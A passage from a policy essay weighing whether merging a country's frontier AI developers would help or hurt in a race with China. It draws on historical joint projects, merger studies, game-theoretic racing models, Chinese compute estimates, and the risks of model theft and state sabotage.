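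The members' behaviour is better evidence that they found SEMATECH useful. Most kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, though three had left by 1993, complaining that too much was going to equipment makers. The project was originally all-American and turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, but by the early 2000s five of its 13 members were foreign. This gives hope that a bloc's AI project could later admit its rivals, although the chipmakers were sharing manufacturing methods and did not fear that another member would use them to dominate the world.

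### CERN and ITER

CERN, the laboratory that Brundage took as his model, pools money for expensive machines while teams of scientists compete to use them. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, smashes protons together inside two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. A separate collaboration of about 3,000 people built and runs each detector. The two detectors have different designs, and the teams analyse their data independently.

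On July 4, 2012, both teams announced that they had found a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson. Their measurements of its mass differed by only about 1%, so physicists could be confident that neither had been misled by a fault in its equipment. Independent teams don't catch every false alarm immediately. In December 2015, both reported hints of another particle, but the hints disappeared the following summer when the teams had collected more data. Still, each team had a reason to check its result carefully, because the other would soon publish its own.

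CERN also slowed down after an accident at its collider. On September 19, 2008, nine days after the first beam circled the machine, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets. Repairs took more than a year. CERN then ran the collider at about half its intended energy until it could strengthen the remaining connections. Physicists at an American collider near Chicago were also looking for the Higgs boson at the time, so the delay could have let them find it first.

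In this case, a joint project chose caution over speed. But CERN would have lost only prestige by coming second, and another accident would have wrecked its own machine. The managers of an AI project might be much less patient if they thought coming second would endanger their country.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how slow an international project can be. It grew out of a proposal made at a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The members spent years on the design and then argued for about 18 months over whether to build it in France or Japan. In November 2006 the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea signed the agreement to build it. At the time, they hoped to switch it on in 2016.

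That date moved to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In July 2024 ITER's managers announced a new plan to begin research in 2034 and first use the reactor's full fusion fuel in 2039. The machine that starts up in 2034 should be more complete than the one in the earlier plans, so the 18-year delay slightly exaggerates how far the project has slipped.

Shared control contributed to ITER's delays. Members contribute mostly finished parts, because each wants its own companies to get the work and the experience. South Korea and Europe, for example, make sections of the same steel vessel, which have to fit together very precisely. ITER's central managers can't simply move money from a late supplier to a better one in another country. But ITER is also the first machine of its kind, and the pandemic held up work. Nobody knows how long one country would have taken to build it alone.

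Safety checks caused some of the delay. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding the vessel until it had answered questions about radiation shielding and other matters. Engineers then found defects in the vessel sections and cracks in cooling pipes, and removed parts of the machine for repair. ITER's managers could not overrule the regulator. An AI project with an equally independent regulator would be more likely to stop for safety problems, but few of the published plans include a regulator that the project doesn't control.

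ITER didn't end rivalry between its members either. China and South Korea still run their own experimental fusion machines and compete to hold hot fuel for longer. MacAskill's proposed international AI project would avoid some of these problems because it would have an American majority and ban competing training runs.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google's merger of its two main AI laboratories is the only case here that involves a frontier developer. Google started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The two labs worked separately and sometimes built similar language models. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Google a serious commercial rival. On April 20, 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the two labs would become Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis.

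Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build systems more safely. The new lab combined the two labs' research staff, computing power and work on language models. Google already owned both labs, so it gained no chips, but it could use more of them on one model instead of dividing them between two.

The first result was Gemini, which Google released in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. People from the two labs had reportedly begun working on it together before Pichai's announcement, though. Google was also spending much more on chips, and every leading lab was improving its models quickly, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which hadn't merged with anyone. Gemini's release therefore doesn't show whether the merger saved any time.

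Later releases are even harder to interpret. By 2025 Google's models were among the best in the world, so the merger clearly didn't cripple its research. This is useful evidence that combining two strong labs doesn't have to lead to years of confusion. But Google owned both labs and could impose a decision on them. Five companies with different shareholders, software and chips would be harder to combine.

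The merger of Brain and DeepMind probably reduced competition between them, but Google merged them to compete with OpenAI, and that competition continued afterwards. Google still released products in a hurry. In February 2024 it had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people after users found that the model produced absurd historical images. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the document describing the model's safety tests. If a bloc merged its developers to catch up with another bloc, the merged developers might behave similarly.

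### Mergers between research rivals

The best evidence on ordinary mergers comes from the pharmaceutical industry, where economists can follow individual drugs from the laboratory to the market. In their 2019 paper *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale found that after drug companies in Europe merged, both the merged companies and their remaining competitors spent less on research and obtained fewer patents.

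A company may not want to finish developing a drug that would take sales from one it already has. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that companies that bought drugs already in development were less likely to continue with those that competed with their own. The paper estimates that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions studied, the buyer aimed to shut down the competing project.

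A merged AI company might cancel overlapping models for the same reason. A government project meant to build AGI as soon as possible would have little reason to protect an old product, so the drug studies apply better to a corporate merger or a chartered monopoly.

The effect of a merger also seems to depend on how many companies remain. Igami and Uetake's 2020 study, *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, covers a period in which the number of hard-disk makers fell from about a dozen to three. In their model, companies have more reason to innovate as their number rises from one to about three, but further competitors add little. If AI works the same way, merging five developers into three would barely change their incentive to improve their AI models, while a monopoly would weaken it.

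Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that some market power could encourage AI research, because a company that expects large profits has more reason to invest. They add that a patent can protect a drug for years, whereas other developers can match today's best AI model about six months later, at much lower cost. A merged AI company that stopped innovating would soon face competition unless the law kept other developers out.

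### Why companies that merge are hard to compare with those that don't

Companies don't merge at random, so comparing those that merged with those that didn't can make a helpful merger look harmful, or the reverse. Suppose a drug company with few promising medicines would have cut its research spending by 20% on its own, but it merges and cuts spending by only 10%. A healthy competitor that doesn't merge raises its spending by 5%. Comparing the two would suggest that the merger reduced research spending by 15 percentage points, when it actually left spending 10 points higher than it would have been.

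*Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, a 2007 study of 383 companies by Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson, found that large drug companies often merged when their patents were about to expire or they had few new products on the way. Their research spending changed by about the same amount as that of companies in similar trouble that had not merged. This doesn't refute the later European study, which also tried to correct for selection and still found a decline. But such corrections can't account for problems in a company's laboratories that its managers know about but that don't appear in the data.

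SEMATECH's members were also unusual. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size to predict which companies would join, but size predicted membership too weakly to help. Economists can also study only mergers that went ahead, and competition authorities block some of the mergers they expect to do the most harm. The mergers studied may therefore have been less harmful than a merger of every frontier developer in a country would be.

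Historical cases have a similar problem. People remember the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. The German government also took charge of atomic research during the war, but its bureaucracy was inefficient, and the German Post Office paid for separate uranium work. Together, the two programmes suggest that money, priority and good management affected the speed of research at least as much as state control did, which would be easy to miss from the American project alone.

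### Which cases resemble a bloc-level AI project

The Manhattan Project is the closest match for a secret government project driven by fear of a foreign rival. But it began without commercial products, whereas an AI project would have to absorb companies that already serve huge numbers of customers. Google DeepMind is the closest match for the practical work of joining AI teams, though that merger was much smaller than a bloc would be. ITER is the closest match for a treaty project whose members share control. Livermore is the clearest example of what could go wrong later, once a monopoly has ambitious scientists and impatient customers.

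| Case | Rivalry inside the group | Pace | Slowing down when there was reason to | Resemblance to a bloc-level AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Continued between institutions until leaders chose among methods | Very fast, with huge funding and high priority | Brief check in Chicago; work continued after the German threat faded | Strong for a secret state project |
| Livermore and Los Alamos | Returned in 1952 | Possibly faster for small warheads | Both stopped test explosions when the government banned them | Strong for what happens inside a monopoly over time |
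| SEMATECH | Fell in shared manufacturing research; continued in chip design and sales | Unclear; members probably spent less on research | No comparable danger arose | Weak for a merger; useful for pooling between separate labs |
| CERN | Continued between detector teams | Shared a machine that few countries could afford alone | Yes, after the accident in 2008 | Weak; members had little to fear from coming second |
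| ITER | Members kept their own fusion programmes | Start slipped from 2016 to 2034 | Yes, when the French regulator intervened | Moderate for a treaty project |
| Google DeepMind | Probably fell between the two labs; continued with other companies | Fast, but the merger's share is unknown | Little sign of it | Moderate; real AI labs, but with one owner from the start |
| Drug company mergers | Fell where products overlapped | Research often declined, though selection may explain some of it | The studies don't measure this | Weak for a state project; better for a corporate merger |

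## How a rival bloc would respond

Even a smooth merger of America's AI developers could slow the race with China, speed it up or leave it much the same, depending on how Chinese leaders responded. According to the 2024 Forethought note, a merger that sped up American AI now could reduce racing later, because the further ahead the United States is, the less it gains by hurrying. The merged project would reach human-level AI with a longer lead. It could use that lead to pause before developing superintelligence, at a point when safety work would be particularly valuable.

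Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote the note, give several reasons why this might not happen. China could merge its own developers, and might do it more efficiently than the United States. It could try harder to steal the American project's models. It could obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And American leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson don't estimate the size of any of these effects, and they accept that they could be wrong about China's response, since China may not have enough compute to keep up.

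### The size of the American lead

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Other recent estimates are similar. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The center thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

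Chinese state media describe the same contest differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Both descriptions can be true. If the best American model scores 93 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 90, the gap is about 3%. But if Chinese models improve by only 0.4 points a month, they need seven and a half months to close it. The gap in months is more useful to leaders who want to know how long they can safely pause.

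### When the lead grows and when it shrinks

Suppose the best American lab would finish Gan's takeoff period in month 18 and the best Chinese developer in month 25, so the lead is seven months. Merging three equal American labs would bring the American date forward to month 12.5, by the earlier calculation. The same equation gives a date for China if its developers merge too:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 3.24/√*m*.

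Here *T* is the month in which China finishes, and *m* is the factor by which the merger multiplies the compute of China's best developer. The constant 3.24 makes *T* equal 25 when *m* is 1. The equation assumes that Chinese compute doubles every six months, like OpenAI's, which may overestimate China's growth.

| What happens | United States finishes | China finishes | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
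| Neither side merges | Month 18 | Month 25 | 7 months |
| The United States merges and China doesn't react | Month 12.5 | Month 25 | 12.5 months |
| Both merge, and China's best developer gets 2.4 times the compute | Month 12.5 | Month 19.5 | 7 months |
| Both merge, and China's best developer gets three times the compute | Month 12.5 | Month 18.25 | 5.75 months |
| China doesn't merge but delays the American project by six months | Month 18.5 | Month 25 | 6.5 months |
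| China merges, triples its compute and causes the same delay | Month 18.5 | Month 18.25 | None |
| China steals the finished model | Month 12.5 | Month 12.5 | None at first |

If the American and Chinese mergers each triple the leading developer's compute, the American lead is shorter than if nobody had merged. The extra chips save China 6.75 months and the United States 5.5, because China has more work left to speed up. The United States extends its lead only if its merger is much more effective than China's, or if China can't or won't merge.

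Theft could also shorten the lead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest discounting a lead by the chance that China will steal the model. If separate labs are seven months ahead and face a 20% chance of theft, their expected lead is 5.6 months. A merged project with a 12.5-month lead and a 55% chance of theft would have about the same expected lead. In practice, the project would have either the whole lead or almost none of it, and its managers might not know which when they decided whether to pause.

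A long lead improves safety only if the project uses the time for testing. If a president's deadline leaves one month for testing, a project with a 12.5-month lead does no more testing than the hurried companies it replaced. A project with a 5.75-month lead could test for five months and still release first, in month 17.5. But in that case the Chinese project would also finish nearly seven months sooner than without either merger, and American testing wouldn't make the Chinese model safer.

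In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a longer lead can come with less caution. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A merger that raised the lead from seven months to 12.5 but doubled the enmity would lower that level by about a tenth.

### Whether China would merge its developers

China has more developers than the United States, and they compete harder on price. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. The number is still growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry, which it compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have begun building their own models.

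*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes how rough competition among Chinese AI companies has become. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent. Companies hire away one another's best researchers, and provincial governments fund rival companies because each wants credit for the next DeepSeek. Chinese commentators call this *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so fierce that it exhausts everyone who takes part.

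The state gives these companies substantial help without choosing between them. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes the official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The government's part includes power stations, data centres and a protected market for Chinese chips. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a national scheme sends computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap electricity. Cities give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute, and sometimes outbid one another. A national AI fund worth 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) requires provinces to contribute their own money.

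China has also started to pool data. In October 2026 it opened a state company, China National Data Group, to develop the country's data and support its AI plans, as reported in China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Like the American Genesis Mission, the company pools a resource that AI developers need without merging the developers.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. China's AI Plus plan aims for 70% "deep integration" of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AGI is not the main official goal, but DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching it, and the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have called it their mission.

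An official plan is weak evidence of what leaders privately want. Chan adds that China's armed forces have long sought to use AI in attack and defence. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach, and cites new signs that party officials take superintelligence seriously.

Beijing has the legal power to order a merger if it wants one, but making it work would be harder. Provincial officials win promotion by producing visible local successes, and many have put public money into companies that would disappear in a merger. Lin thinks the central government already struggles to coordinate its AI industry. This is a reason to doubt that China would merge its developers more efficiently than the United States, though Chinese companies would have less chance of resisting in court.

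### What happened after the chip controls

China's response to American limits on chips is the closest precedent. During his first term, President Trump stopped Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from having its chips made in Taiwan, and blocked exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In 2022 and 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and more of the tools for making them. Chan says these measures sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and accelerated its decades-old effort to make its own chips. He calls the result "Manhattan Project-like", with Huawei coordinating factories and equipment makers. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the country's AI chips.

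This suggests that China would react strongly to an American merger, but it might not copy one. The chip programme has a lead company and plenty of state support, yet Huawei still competes with Cambricon and others. China might likewise put one AI developer in charge of a shared national effort and let the rest stay in business. That could give its best developer the extra compute in the example without ending Chinese commercial racing. China might also react less strongly than it did to the chip controls, because those took away something Chinese companies needed, whereas an American merger wouldn't directly deprive them of anything.

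### What a Chinese project could pool

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far China is behind in compute. Epoch AI bought satellite images of the site for *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) and counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much electricity the computers can use. Cottier and Bye then worked out which Huawei chips were probably available when each building opened.

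In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Cottier and Bye estimate that three finished buildings at the Chinese site hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is still one of the biggest in China, where a broad search by Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. They project that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

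Chip sales are a better guide to a whole country's compute than a single site. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, for a total of roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than SpaceXAI alone used at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

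Together, the 910C chips and the rented compute come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. China's true total is higher, because this figure leaves out Nvidia chips inside China, older Huawei chips and chips from other Chinese makers. But more than half of the 1.7 million is in other countries, and China could lose access to it in the kind of crisis that might lead to a merger.

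The rival bloc will be slow to make more of its own chips. Huawei is on course to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

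A Chinese merger could still help China's best developer a lot. The fewer chips that developer starts with, the more a merger multiplies them. If five equal Chinese developers merged, *m* in the equation would be 5, and China would finish in month 15.5, only three months behind the merged American project. But this would be a one-time gain, and the American lead would start to widen again if Chinese compute then grew more slowly than American compute. An American government that expected this would have less reason to hurry, whether or not it had merged its own labs.

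### Why both sides might race towards a shared disaster

It seems natural to expect two governments to hold back if they both think a race could end in catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. In this model, two countries are developing AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. The longer they spend on safety research first, the more likely the AGI is to be safe. The model uses five symbols:

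- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *V* is the value of safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the country that comes second.
- *D* is the harm that each country suffers if the AGI is unsafe, whoever deployed it.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.

The country that deploys first can expect

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other country can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

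The expected harm, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with coming second. As long as second place is worth less than half the prize, going first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

The size of the disaster doesn't appear in this condition at all.

Suppose the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 8, each country loses 500 in a disaster, and second place is worth nothing. The country that goes first can expect 80 − 100 − 8, or −28, and the other can expect −100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. If the disaster were twice as bad, both figures would fall by 100, and going first would still be better by 72. Tan calls the cases where countries deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

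Under nuclear deterrence, a country that holds off on a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also holds off, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's model, by contrast, the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting protects nobody.

The result depends largely on that assumption. Suppose that if one country waits, the rival deploys only with some probability *r*, and otherwise nobody does. In the example, waiting then carries an expected loss of 100*r*, compared with 28 for going first, so waiting is better if *r* is below 28%. If the disaster is twice as bad, waiting is better as long as *r* is below 64%. So when the rival might hold back, a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive. Tan notes that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, both sides can settle on safe development if the danger is larger than the advantage of being first. That model covers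 the choice before a race begins, while Tan's starts when the race is already under way.

A rival's response also depends on how much it expects to gain from finishing second. In the example, neither country would hurry to deploy if the runner-up could expect at least 45% of the prize. Officials may expect that much if they think AI, like electricity, will make every country richer whoever invents it, but they won't if they expect the winner to dominate the world. A merger under state control could move Chinese leaders from the first view towards the second.

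The race gets worse when a country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe but its rival's only 70%. Its expected loss from coming second is now 150, so the advantage of going first rises from 72 to 122. Both sides could believe this about each other, and the side more worried about disaster would feel more pressure to go first.

Tan expects the harm to cancel out with more than two players too, so the model by itself doesn't favour either a merger or separate companies. For a bloc, it suggests that a rival needs either a reason to expect restraint or a decent outcome from coming second. MacAskill's plan to give countries outside the project a share of its profits is one attempt to provide that outcome.

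### Theft and sabotage

Stealing models from a single American project would probably be harder than stealing them from five companies, but the project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought warns that serious attacks could begin sooner, before the project's defences were ready. If the project grew larger than all the companies it replaced, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

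Chinese labs also train on answers collected from American models, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation helps them only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain their progress. But a merged project could stop it more easily than competing companies can, by not selling its best models. Its lead over Chinese labs would then grow for a reason unrelated to chips, and the public would lose access to the best AI.

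Stealing a model wouldn't give China the chips to run it on. In the example, theft brings the lead to zero in month 12.5. But with several times China's compute, the American project could run more copies of the same model and use them to develop the next one. China would then fall behind again unless it could keep stealing.

Sabotage would be a more direct answer to a long American lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would try to disable the project. They might start with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, then target power supplies and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. The paper predicts that this threat will discourage any country from trying to build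 superintelligence alone. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice the project and would be unlikely to wait passively for the result.

If they are right, the lead-size argument has a serious weakness. A long lead would let the United States relax, but it would also give China more reason to attack. A country that is 12.5 months behind has no AGI of its own to deploy early, so sabotage may look like its only chance. One merged project could also be an easier target than five companies, particularly if it gathered its chips in a few places. The security chief in Harris and Harris's account expected repairs after one cheap attack to take at least six months, which is longer than the time pooling saves in the example.

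The threat of attack might also make the leader more careful. American officials who expected an attack once their AI passed a certain level would have a reason to stop below it or negotiate. For that to work, both sides would need to know what the level was and when the project was getting close. Outsiders can't detect a better algorithm from photographs of a data centre, so China could attack a project that was years from superintelligence or miss one that had almost reached it.

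*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a story that includes several of these responses. In the story, China begins merging its AI research under its leading company in mid-2026, gathers chips at a secure site beside a nuclear power station, and steals an American model in early 2027. In one of the two endings, the American president transfers smaller labs' chips to the leading lab, which uses its larger lead to slow down and build safer AI. The story shows how one merger could lead to another, but its events are invented, so they aren't evidence that real governments would act this way. Mid-2026 has passed without a Chinese merger, though this doesn't rule out the rest happening later.

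### Whether two projects could agree more easily than many companies

Two projects would have much simpler relations than today's companies do. Five American developers and ten Chinese ones would make 105 pairs of rivals, each with its own reasons for suspicion, while two projects would make only one pair. If the two governments agreed to a pause, each could order its own project to stop, and neither could blame a private company for a breach.

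Most of this advantage doesn't require a merger, because two governments can sign an agreement and then use their own laws to bind any number of companies. A merger would help mainly if those laws were hard to enforce, for instance if a small team could hide its work from the regulator. Chan recommends that the two countries develop common safety protocols and perhaps channels for sharing information about suspicious uses of AI. Separate companies could take part in both.

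Two state projects might also be harder to check than private companies. A company's cloud suppliers, competitors and former staff can report it for breaking a limit. A secret government project would have far fewer such outsiders, and its staff might go to prison for talking to a foreign inspector.

Tan suggests monitoring compute through the chips, having independent auditors inspect developers, and requiring developers to be able to explain how their models work. If these checks showed that a rival was still far from AGI, the leader could safely slow down. But if they showed that a rival was about to succeed, a country might rush to deploy its own unfinished system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a promise to share the benefits, so that the country in second place had less to fear.

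The Horinger estimate suggests how much the two sides could check without inspectors. Satellite images were enough to find the site, identify the buildings that probably hold AI chips and see which ones seemed to be running. But the site's compute is probably between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, so if a treaty limited each site to 100,000, nobody could tell from the images whether Horinger complied. Inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips, and each government would have to let them into what might be its most secret project.
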